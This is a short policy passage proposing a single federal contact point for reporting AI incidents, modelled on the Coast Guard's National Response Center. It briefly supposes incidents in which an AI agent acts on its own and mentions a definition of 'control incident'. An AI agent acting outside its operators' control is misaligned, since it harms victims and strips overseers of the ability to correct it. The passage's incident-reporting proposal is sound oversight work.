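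A single contact point for reports would help, because 22 US federal agencies already have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of chemical spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then passes each to the right agency. An equivalent for AI should accept reports from victims who cannot tell whether an AI agent acted on its own or on someone's instructions, even though the October definition of a control incident depends on that distinction.
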